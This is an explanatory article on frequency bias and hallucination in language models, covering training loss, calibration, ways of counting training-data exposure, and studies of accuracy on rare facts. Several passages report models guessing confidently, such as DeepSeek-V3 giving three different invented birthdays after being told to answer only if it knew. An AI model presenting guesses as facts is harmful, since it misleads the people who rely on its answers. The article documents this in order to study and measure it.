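# Do Language Models Repeat What Is Common Instead of What Is True? How Frequency Bias and Hallucination Are Tested

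## What the claim says and how a model could come to behave this way

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, called the corpus, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. The chatbots that people ask factual questions are language models with further training. Because a language model learns from what people have written, it may repeat whatever they wrote most often, whether or not it is correct or, when someone asks for a recommendation, the best choice. This suspected tendency is called frequency bias. It overlaps with hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible but false statement as fact. However, a model can also hallucinate something that isn't common, such as a date of birth that nobody ever wrote down, and a common belief that it repeats may be true.

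### Predicting the next word

Pretraining, the first stage of training, works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the model produces a probability for every token that could follow. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that did follow, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The average penalty over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and training lowers it through many small adjustments to the model. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. The statements in the corpus carry no "true/false" labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

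The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in the text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) calls a model at that point an ideal estimator. No real model reaches it, because matching the whole distribution would take a prohibitive amount of training data, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes. But minimizing the loss still moves the model's probabilities toward those proportions wherever there is enough text to learn from.

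Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus answer the same question, 70 of them with the same false answer and 30 with the true one, and that nothing else about the documents separates the two groups. Write q for the probability that the model gives to the false answer. The average loss on this question is then

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), that is, at q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61. An even split between the answers costs 0.69, and near-certainty in the false answer (q = 0.99) costs 1.39. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.99 would pay 3.23, more than five times the minimum, and further pretraining on these documents would push it back towards the falsehood.

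A frequency-matching model is a hypothetical model that gives each answer exactly the share it had in the training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) uses it as a baseline in experiments with contradictory text, where a model can show a preference for the correct answer only by giving it a larger share than the baseline does.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software chooses words from the model's probabilities. If it samples, drawing an answer at random according to those probabilities, the frequency-matching model gives the false answer in 70% of conversations. If it always picks the likeliest answer, the model gives the false one every time. Two testers could therefore report error rates of 70% and 100% for the same model. Many systems do something in between, discarding the least likely tokens before they sample. Nucleus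 sampling keeps only the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 0.7 or lower would eliminate the true answer in this example. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this truncation as one of the ways correct but rare answers get lost.

The assumption that the documents differ only in their answers seldom holds in practice. If the 30 correct documents are textbooks and the 70 false ones are forum posts, a model lowers its loss by telling the two apart, and after a passage in textbook style it should give the true answer a probability close to 1. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses this in an artificial corpus where accurate statements tend to appear next to other accurate statements, so a model predicts the second statement better if it infers from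 the first whether the passage is reliable. Counts over a whole corpus are therefore only a rough guide to what a model will answer, and the wording of the question can change which documents are relevant and what share of them are correct.

There is direct evidence that finished assistants do not simply follow word counts. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected short answers in 96 categories from 105 models. The models' favourite answer was also the given answer that appears most often in general text in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92% of the vegetable answers and potato only 4 of 828. The favourite answer's average share was 63%, whereas sampling by word frequency would have given it 12%. However, the comparison counts a word's appearances anywhere in text. It does not measure how often people reply "carrot" when asked for a vegetable,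 which is the more relevant count for next-word prediction.

Still, language models can favour probable text even when a task has exactly one correct output. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then a leading model, decode messages written in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding rule was the same.

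### Exposure, calibration and abstention

Exposure is how often an entity or statement occurs in the text a model trained on. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured it for OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public, by counting every occurrence of an entity's name and its aliases without counting overlaps twice.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often the events happen. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure a model's confidence by sampling many answers to one question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share of the answers. They also explain why pretraining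 tends to produce calibration. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement.

A model calibrated in this way can still repeat common falsehoods. In the 70/30 example, the frequency-matching model correctly predicts how likely each claim is to appear in the next document, yet it gives a false claim a probability of 0.7. Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference between what people write and what is true with a survey of American adults, in which roughly 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat, and 10% were unsure. A model that sampled from those proportions would say the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten, although the evidence does not justify a 10% probability that it is. Models can also learn errors from text that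 contains no false statements. They have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Many tests give zero points for both an abstention and a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The older model had slightly higher accuracy but made nearly three times as many errors. A study of rare facts that reports only accuracy therefore cannot distinguish models that abstain from models that make up answers.

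### Four claims and what would count against them

"Models repeat what is common" bundles together four claims, and people often cite evidence for one in support of another.

Claim (a) is that models answer questions about rarely stated facts less accurately than questions about often stated ones. To test it, a researcher groups facts by how often they appear in the training data and compares the error rates, making sure that the rare facts are not harder for some other reason. Equal error rates across the groups would count against the claim.

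The plainest form of the suspicion is claim (b), that a common falsehood beats a rarer truth. Testing it requires questions for which the corpus contains both answers and the false one is more common. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses this condition to define a "shortcut", a wrong candidate that is paired with the task at hand more often in pretraining text than the correct candidate is. If models answered such questions correctly about as reliably as questions where the truth is in the majority, that would be strong evidence against claim (b). A weaker result is also possible. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 0.45 in the 70/30 case would still favour the falsehood, but by much less than frequency matching would predict. Whether that counts for or against the claim depends on whether the claim is about the model's answers or its tendency, and researchers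 need to decide which before running the test.

Claim (c) can hold even when everything the model says is true. For example, a model asked for a good hotel or suitable software may recommend a well-known option over a better one. This is difficult to test because it requires a measure of quality that does not itself depend on fame. Given such a measure, the claim is false if models recommend obscure and famous options equally often when their quality is equal, and recommend the better one when it is not.

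Claim (d) is that errors fall more heavily on under-represented groups, such as speakers of languages with little text online. Equal error rates across groups would refute it. If a gap persisted between groups with the same exposure, the unequal burden would be real, but frequency would not explain it. Badhe and colleagues describe another possible cause. Software that splits English text efficiently into tokens tends to break words of other languages into many fragments, which makes text in those languages harder to learn from.

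Claims (a) and (b) are the easiest to confuse, but (a) can hold while (b) fails. In a corpus with no false statements, no falsehood can outnumber a truth, so claim (b) cannot explain a model's errors. Yet Kalai and colleagues show that a model pretrained on error-free text should still make errors, especially on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which it cannot infer from a pattern. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a similar result for facts that appear exactly once. These errors arise because rare facts provide little training signal. Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected adjustment to the model is proportional to how often a fact occurs, and that for a rare fact a generic guess can have a lower loss. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, telling it to answer only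 if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. None of the three dates is a popular misconception, and their disagreement suggests that the model was guessing rather than repeating a common claim.

More exposure helps in the birthday case because the added text is correct, but more exposure to a popular myth makes the model's answers worse. A finding that accuracy rises with exposure therefore supports (a) but provides very little evidence about (b).

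Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can reduce common misconceptions, but it can also damage calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, across six pairs of models, training on instructions raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. Web search can supply a rare fact or a correction, but it can also supply a popular error, because the model predicts its answer from text that includes the retrieved pages.

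### Why everyday questions cannot separate frequency from truth

A model that repeats the most frequent answer and a perfectly truthful one will both name Paris as the capital of France. They will agree on most everyday questions, because people mostly get ordinary facts right and make their mistakes in different ways, so the correct answer tends to be mentioned most often. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020) uses the same premise to explain why people find repeated statements more believable. Where truth is more prevalent than falsehood, repetition is a reasonable cue. *Web Question Answering* (Dumais, Banko and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that also used the web's redundancy to find answers, and its accuracy improved greatly as it analysed more matching passages.

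The cue's reliability depends on the subject and on which sources copy from others. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) compared 55 websites with stock data and 38 with flight data. The value that most sites gave was correct for 90.8% of stock items and 86.4% of flight items. The flight sites disagreed less, but their majority was wrong more often because some had copied wrong values from others. When the researchers kept only one site from each group of copiers, the flight figure rose to 92.7%. The stock figure may slightly overstate the majority's accuracy, because the stock values treated as correct were themselves chosen by a vote among five financial sites, while those for flights came from the airlines.

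How common an option is can hint at the correct answer even in exams. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) estimated how much of Wikipedia relates to each option in sets of science questions. Always choosing the most prevalent option, without reading the question, scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. Beating chance on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model can tell what is true from what is common.

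A model in training can pick up the same shortcut. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models on questions such as which of two countries is larger. Larger countries tend to get more mentions (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so naming the more mentioned country often works. It fails for France and Brazil, because France has 211.5 million mentions in the corpus and Brazil has 67.3 million, but Brazil is some fifteen times the size. Early in training, the models tended to choose the more mentioned country. Later they tended to choose whichever country stood in a particular position in the question. They began to favour the correct answer only after that, and only if they were given enough examples of the task. When the researchers evened out the number of mentions in the training text, the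 early phase became much weaker, which is good evidence that the uneven counts caused it.

The habit faded, but late in training the small models were still more accurate on pairs where the correct country was also the one mentioned more often. An average over all pairs hides that difference, which shows up only when pairs like France and Brazil are scored separately.

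## Counting how often a statement appears in training data

Comparing France with Brazil required counting how often the training text mentioned each country. Even to count one country, Chan and colleagues had to add up "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." They also kept running totals so that they could match each saved version of a model to the text used up to that point. A whole statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", is harder to count because people can word it in so many ways. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for a direct count, some of which don't involve the training text at all.

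### Page views and database records

The easiest substitute is the number of times people have opened an entity's Wikipedia page. These figures are public and go back to July 2015, and tests of rare facts have often used them. But page views don't measure how much text about the entity a model could have learned from. A film star's death can bring a page millions of visits in a week while adding little to what people have written. The count may also include visits made after the developer collected the training text, which have no bearing on what the model could have learned. Finally, all facts about an entity share its page's count, so Dante's birthplace and his wife's name get the same score.

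Wikidata, a database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. The number of statements about an entity indicates how thoroughly contributors have documented it. That count doesn't measure how often people repeat the statements, because Wikidata needs to hold each one only once, and bulk imports can give an obscure asteroid a long record. Wikidata is more useful as a list of names and facts to look for in a corpus.

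### Searching for exact text

When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it directly. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that counts how often any string of text appears in a collection of 5 trillion tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Sorting puts the two entries that begin with "an" next to each other, and "an" occurs twice because there are two of them. The program finds the first and last matching entries in a large corpus by repeatedly halving the list, then calculates the count from their positions. Doubling the corpus adds only about one step to each search. On 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, although the index fills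 10 terabytes of disk.

The search also gives the location of every match, so a researcher can read the passages and see what comes next. In one corpus, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appears 42 times, and the next token is "Approach" every time. Liu and colleagues used such counts to build a predictor that applies frequency matching to exact wording. It finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the corpus and gives each possible next token a probability equal to the share of those occurrences it follows. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of the tokens in human-written documents. But it recalled facts poorly, probably because the matching stretch was often too short to show what the passage was about.

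Exact search undercounts statements that appear in different wordings or languages. A search for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" misses "Australia's capital, Canberra" and the same statement in French. Researchers therefore usually search for names, which vary less than sentences.

### Exposure and popularity in 7.4 trillion tokens

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Jamshid Mozafari, Bhawna Piryani and Adam Jatowt used infini-gram to test how well page views approximate exposure. They searched the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, which have about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Indexing the text took 16 machines a week. They drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata for each of five types (people, locations, organizations, works of art and products) and had GPT-4.1 remove aliases that could also mean something else,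 such as "us" for the United States. Then they ranked the entities of each type by exposure and kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common, for a total of 2,000.

The researchers compared exposure with page views up to the end of 2024, when the corpus ends, and with the models' own judgements of popularity, which they collected in two ways. In the first, a model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the second, the model chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers took the majority vote over three attempts. They turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each entity the strength that best accounts for its wins and losses. Comparing all pairs among 5,000 entities would have taken about 750 million prompts, so they kept only 400 entities of each type.

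The results are rank correlations with exposure, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with exposure | All 400 | 200 rarest | 200 commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
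| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The choice of sample produces much of the pattern that the researchers interpret as page views tracking exposure well overall but failing for rare entities. If every common entity had more page views than every rare one, but views had no relation to exposure within either half, the correlation over all 400 entities would still be 0.75. This is because the average ranks of the two halves lie 100 places either side of the middle, and that gap alone accounts for 10,000 of the total rank variance of about 13,333. The observed correlation of 0.76 could therefore arise even if page views did little more than separate common entities from rare ones.

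Within each half, the narrow range has the opposite effect and can lower the correlation. The rarest 200 of 5,000 entities may differ by only a few mentions, so chance can change their order. A value of 0.10 therefore doesn't establish that page views are useless for rare entities. The study also leaves out the 4,600 entities of each type between the rarest and the most common, which would have shown how well page views work across the ordinary range.

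Comparing measures within the same column is fairer, since the restricted range affects them all. Among the rarest entities, the 32B model's pairwise choices correlate more strongly with exposure than page views do (0.31 against 0.10). This is some evidence that models pick up differences in exposure that page views don't reflect, though 0.31 is still weak. The paper goes further and concludes that the judgements align more closely with exposure than with page views. Testing that would require the correlation between judgements and page views, but the results table only reports correlations with exposure. These correlations also don't show whether a model that recognizes which entities are famous tends to recommend them.

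### Mentions that string search misses

Those counts depend on finding entities by name. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, show how this can fail, using a Wikipedia article about the American football player Josh Allen. "Buffalo" means the Buffalo Bills, Allen's team, in one sentence and the city in another, and elsewhere the article calls the Bills just "the team". A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses the shorter references, while a search for "Buffalo" also returns mentions of the city and the animal.

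Entity linking is meant to solve this by using the surrounding words to match each mention to an entity. On English Wikipedia, LMEnt combines the hyperlinks that editors have added with the output of two programs. A linking program compares the context of a name with descriptions of the entities it might mean, and coreference software connects phrases such as "the team" or "their" to a name elsewhere in the article. Together, the three sources yielded 400 million mentions in 3.6 billion tokens.

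The researchers compared this index with four kinds of string search on 1,000 entities. They sampled up to 100 retrieved passages per entity and method, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each one referred to the entity. LMEnt found more correct passages than the string searches for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the kind of search. Its precision, the share of retrieved passages that were correct, stayed at 97% or above even for the longest lists of results. Precision fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases. Adding aliases did more harm than good because many are ambiguous. For example, the aliases listed for Buffalo include "City of Light", which more often means Paris. This supports the alias check in Mozafari and colleagues' study, although dropping an alias also leaves its genuine mentions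 out of the count.

The test probably understates how much string search misses. The judge accepted only passages that used the entity's name or a recognizable part of it, so LMEnt got little credit for finding mentions like "the team". LMEnt also makes mistakes, but they seem rare. A hand check of 112 mentions found three errors. In one, the software had linked "March Ahead", a Bangladeshi political slogan, to a 1929 musical.

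The main drawback is computing time. Annotating Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end processors. The OLMo corpus is about 2,000 times larger, so the same equipment would take about 28 years at that rate. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used an older and lighter program, which processed 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks on one 128-core machine.

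Linking also lets researchers ask whether to count every mention of an entity or only the name used in the question. Pelé, for example, was also Edson Arantes do Nascimento, as Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. In a preliminary test of the model Pythia-12B, they found that changing only the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of question pairs. They then counted both entity mentions and name mentions in the training text. For questions that used the title of the Wikipedia article, the entity's total mentions predicted accuracy even after they controlled for how common the title was (a partial correlation of 0.15), while the title's own frequency added nothing (−0.01). For alternative names, both counts helped, with partial correlations of 0.15 for the entity and 0.06 for the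 name. Adding up mentions under all names is therefore a sensible default, but researchers who use an unusual name in a test should also record how common that name is.

A count of zero is hard to interpret because it may mean that the entity is absent from the data or that the software failed to recognize it. Nishida and colleagues dropped the zeros, which left 4,284 of their 30,560 combinations of fact and name for the Pythia analysis. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded questions with no matching documents. Dropping zeros avoids treating software failures as rare facts, but it also removes many of the cases that matter most to a study of rarity.

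### Counting two names together

The number of times an entity is mentioned is weak evidence of which facts people state about it. Researchers therefore usually count co-occurrences, the passages or documents in which two names both appear, whatever the text says about them. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, assuming that many of them state that he was born there.

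To check the assumption, the researchers drew 300 trivia questions and read one counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% didn't help. So a count of 900 documents may include about 300 that give the answer. The ratio will differ between questions, but reading one document per question can't show by how much.

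Counting pairs within a smaller window should remove some of these coincidences. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counts pairs within the fixed-length sequences used for training. Developers often split documents into such sequences, so two names at opposite ends of a long document may never reach the model together. The smaller window made little difference in this paper's data, where whole-document counts were only about 6% higher. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) requires both names to be in one sentence, as when a sentence about the Boeing 747 also names its manufacturer. This is stricter, but it misses the fact if the sentence naming the manufacturer calls the aircraft "it". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) counts pairs that appear within a set number of tokens of each other and uses the count only as a weak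 signal that a statement is accurate.

Good evidence suggests that counting how often a subject and its answer appear together is a better measure than counting either one alone. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages containing both tracked a model's accuracy more closely than page views or the count for either entity alone. In Kandpal and colleagues' data, the count for one entity no longer predicted accuracy when the two appeared together in fewer than five documents.

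Co-occurrence is much less suitable for testing whether a model repeats a common falsehood instead of a rarer truth. Sydney, Australia's largest city, may well appear in more documents with "Australia" than Canberra does, although hardly any of them call it the capital. If a model named Sydney as the capital, a researcher might conclude from the co-occurrence counts that it had repeated a common false statement. The model could instead have produced the name because it is strongly associated with Australia, and an error with that cause would need a different remedy.

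### Copies, translations and denials

Comparing how often training data states a falsehood and the corresponding truth requires knowing what each passage asserts. An exact search for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" counts a page that opens "Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia" as a statement of the error. Counting pages where "Sydney" and "capital of Australia" appear together has the same problem. Neither method distinguishes pages that spread a myth from pages that refute it, and a well-known myth may have many refutations.

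In practice, researchers can draw a random sample of matches for each claim and label each one as asserting the claim, denying it or only mentioning it. If about a third of 300 passages receive a given label, the margin of error for that share is about five percentage points. A language model can label more passages, but the researcher should first compare its labels with people's. Before relying on Gemini, Gottesman and colleagues had three graduate students judge 100 of the same mentions. However, their task was to decide whether a passage names an entity, which is easier than deciding whether it endorses a claim.

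Whether to count duplicates depends on what the count is for. Ten copies of an article are no more evidence for a claim than one, as with the flight websites that copied each other's errors. But if the count is meant to measure how often a model was trained on the claim, all ten should be included, provided they were all in the training text. This count will be wrong if the searchable corpus differs from the text used in training. It will be too high if the developer removed duplicates after publishing the corpus, and too low if training went through the corpus several times. Some of the LMEnt models went through Wikipedia six times, so they were trained six times even on a singleton, a fact that appears exactly once in the data.

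Searching training data in only one language can undercount facts that also appear in others. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, a multilingual model, but searched only the English part of its training text, and they did not study whether the model could use facts stated in other languages. A fact that is rare in English but common in Portuguese would look rarer than it was. Paraphrase also leads to undercounting within a single language, especially for facts that can be worded in many ways. An explanation of why the sky is blue has far more possible wordings than a date of birth, which has a few standard ones.

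### Models whose training data is closed

These searches are impossible for most commercial chatbots because their developers do not release the training data. Researchers can search an open corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same trivia questions in five collections, and the counts from different collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. For OpenAI's GPT-3, they took counts from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and scaled them up to the presumed size of GPT-3's training data.

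The high correlations justify sorting facts into rare and common groups for a closed model, but not claiming that a particular fact appeared 40 times in its training data. The counts may agree less for the rarest facts than these figures suggest, since the correlations cover questions with anywhere from a few relevant documents to many thousands. An old corpus also contains nothing about recent events.

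Some developers publish the list of tokens their models use, which gives clues about the text used to build it. A common way to build such a list is to repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, so strings that enter the list early tend to be more common. From these lists, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that the training data was 62.6% code for GPT-3.5 and 99.1% English for GPT-2. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) applies similar reasoning to GPT-4o, whose list includes the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress. The name's position in the list implies that it was about 2.6 times as frequent as a polite Chinese word for "hello", and that related pages made up roughly 0.5% of the data. However, a developer may build the token list from a different sample than the one used to train the model. The method is also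 limited to estimating the shares of different sources or the frequency of strings common enough to have their own token, so it cannot count a rare fact.

Other developers release a model's parameters but not its data. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate frequencies from the internal computations of such models. They measured how well a simple linear formula could reproduce the model's step from a subject to an answer, for example from Miles Davis to the trumpet. The formula tends to work better for relations whose subjects and answers often appear together, so they could use its success to estimate frequency. They fitted the relationship between the two on OLMo, where they knew the counts, and applied it to GPT-J, whose data is also open, so they could check the estimates. The estimate for a single term was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31%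 for always guessing the average.

The method is far too imprecise for individual facts. It predicted 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when the researchers used Prince William as the subject and 131 when they used Prince Harry. The true figure was 27,094. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was 346 times too high. Estimates for pairs of names, which would be more useful, were barely better than guessing the average.

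A researcher who has access only to the chatbot can still estimate exposure by asking it which of two entities is more popular. In Mozafari and colleagues' study, these choices tracked exposure at least as well as page views did among rare entities. But the choices come from the model under test, so using them to check whether the model's answers depend on exposure would partly compare the model with itself.

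## Testing whether rarely stated facts are answered worse

In late 2022, two groups independently published large tests of claim (a), that models do worse on rarely stated facts. They measured rarity differently but reached the same main result.

### The tests of 2022

Kandpal and colleagues took questions from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt contained four questions with answers, followed by a fifth for the model to answer. A reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. The researchers grouped the questions by how many training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), leaving out groups with fewer than 500 questions. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around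 10,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of documents in the much smaller GPT-Neo models.

Earlier question sets contained few questions about obscure subjects. In TriviaQA, for example, most questions concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) therefore built PopQA for their paper *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They drew 14,000 facts at random from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as author, director and country, and used templates to turn each fact into a question. They ranked the subjects by Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often a model had met them in training. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

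Even 19% may overstate how much the model recalled. A person's nationality can often be guessed from their name, and a model asked for the colour of something can do fairly well by always answering "red". On questions about countries, accuracy was high and showed no trend with popularity. The trend was clearer for relations such as director, where there are many possible answers and a film's title is little help in guessing the right one. A test of recall should use relations of this kind, or at least report each relation separately. PopQA also accepted any reply that contained a correct answer, so a model could pass by listing several candidates.

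The groups disagreed about whether larger models would solve the problem. On PopQA's least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%, while accuracy on popular subjects improved much more. Mallen and colleagues concluded that size helps mainly with popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also did better on rare facts, but that the gains were slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of its parameter count. Extending the line suggested that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people. That is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, and the line was based on models that differed in size by a factor of only about 300. The calculation shows how slowly BLOOM improved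 with size alone, but it is a poor forecast for models trained on other data or by other methods. A 2026 survey by Badhe and colleagues still describes failures on rare knowledge as persistent, although larger models perform better on average.

### Removing the documents and training again

Both tests compare different questions, and those about rare facts might also be vaguer or have longer answers. Either difference could produce the same curve.

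Kandpal and colleagues first checked whether the rare questions were harder for people. Five people had answered each of a set of Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them, and the researchers compared each person's answer with the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo the paragraph containing the answer, it also did better on rare facts than on common ones. So the models could understand the rare questions but had trouble recalling the answers. This check doesn't establish that low exposure was the reason. For example, rare names might be hard to recall because they break into many unusual tokens.

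To change the exposure directly, the researchers first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of English web pages. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each exposure group, deleted every document that named both the subject and the answer of any one of these questions, and trained a second model on the remaining documents. The second model was much less accurate on facts that had originally appeared in many relevant documents. On facts that had appeared in few, both models did badly and the difference was small.

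This is much better evidence of a cause than the curve, because it compares how two models answered the same questions. The wording, names and accepted answers didn't change, so they can't explain the drop. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers dealt with this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training affected those questions too. A better control would be to subtract the drop on questions whose documents were not deleted. A slight general decline is unlikely to account for the large drops, but it makes their exact size uncertain.

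Only about a third of such documents give the answer, so deleting them also removed a lot of other text about the same people and places from the second model's training data. The experiment compared only keeping all of the documents with keeping none. Cutting 1,000 documents to 100 and then to 10 would show how accuracy changes with the number of documents.

### The same fact from either end

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) compares statements of the same fact that differ in which name comes first. A model from the OLMo family correctly accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. The two statements are equivalent, so any document that supports one supports the other, and a difference in how often people state the fact can't explain the result.

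The researchers collected pairs from Wikidata for four relations that work in both directions. They counted each name in an open training corpus and selected pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other no more than about 1,000. They asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to confirm each fact with a yes or no. For each fact, they tried up to 36 combinations of aliases and counted it as recognized if any combination got a yes. The last column gives the results for pairs in which both names appeared at least 100,000 times, with the question asked in each order.

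| Relation | Common name first | Rare name first | Both names common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% | 66.6%, 67.3% |
| Has a sibling | 78.6% | 67.5% | 78.0%, 77.9% |
| Twinned with | 17.6% | 11.0% | 23.1%, 23.2% |
| Borders | 14.7% | 14.1% | 67.4%, 67.6% |

The order made a statistically significant difference for every relation except borders, and it made none when both names were common. The gap narrowed as the rarer name became more common. For siblings, it fell from 11.1 percentage points to 4.8 when the rarer name's count reached the thousands, and to 0.7 when it reached the tens of thousands. He and colleagues suggest that writers usually make the famous person the subject of a sentence, so models mostly train on the fact in that order. This is plausible, but they didn't count how often each order occurs.

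A famous name at the start may simply make a model more inclined to agree, which would produce the same gap without any difference in knowledge. The test can't rule this out because all its statements were true, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. Adding false statements, such as a famous person paired with someone else's sibling, would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the result is safest to use as a warning about test design. If a test asks about each fact in only one direction, a model may appear not to know something it would have confirmed the other way round.

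### What newer models leave out

A test with fixed questions can only detect gaps that its designers thought to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead asked models to list every fact they knew about a subject. They compared the lists with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Recall is the share of the facts in these sources that the model listed, and precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources supported. A second language model made the comparisons, and it agreed with people on 80% of the 200 that were checked.

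One experiment sampled 200 subjects from each of three levels of popularity, with popularity measured by the number of statements in a subject's Wikidata record.

| Model and measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
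| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 listed a much smaller share of the known facts about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but the sources supported its statements almost as often. Its main failing on obscure subjects was therefore omitting facts. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on both measures for less popular subjects. Llama 4 Scout listed so few facts about any subject that popularity made hardly any difference.

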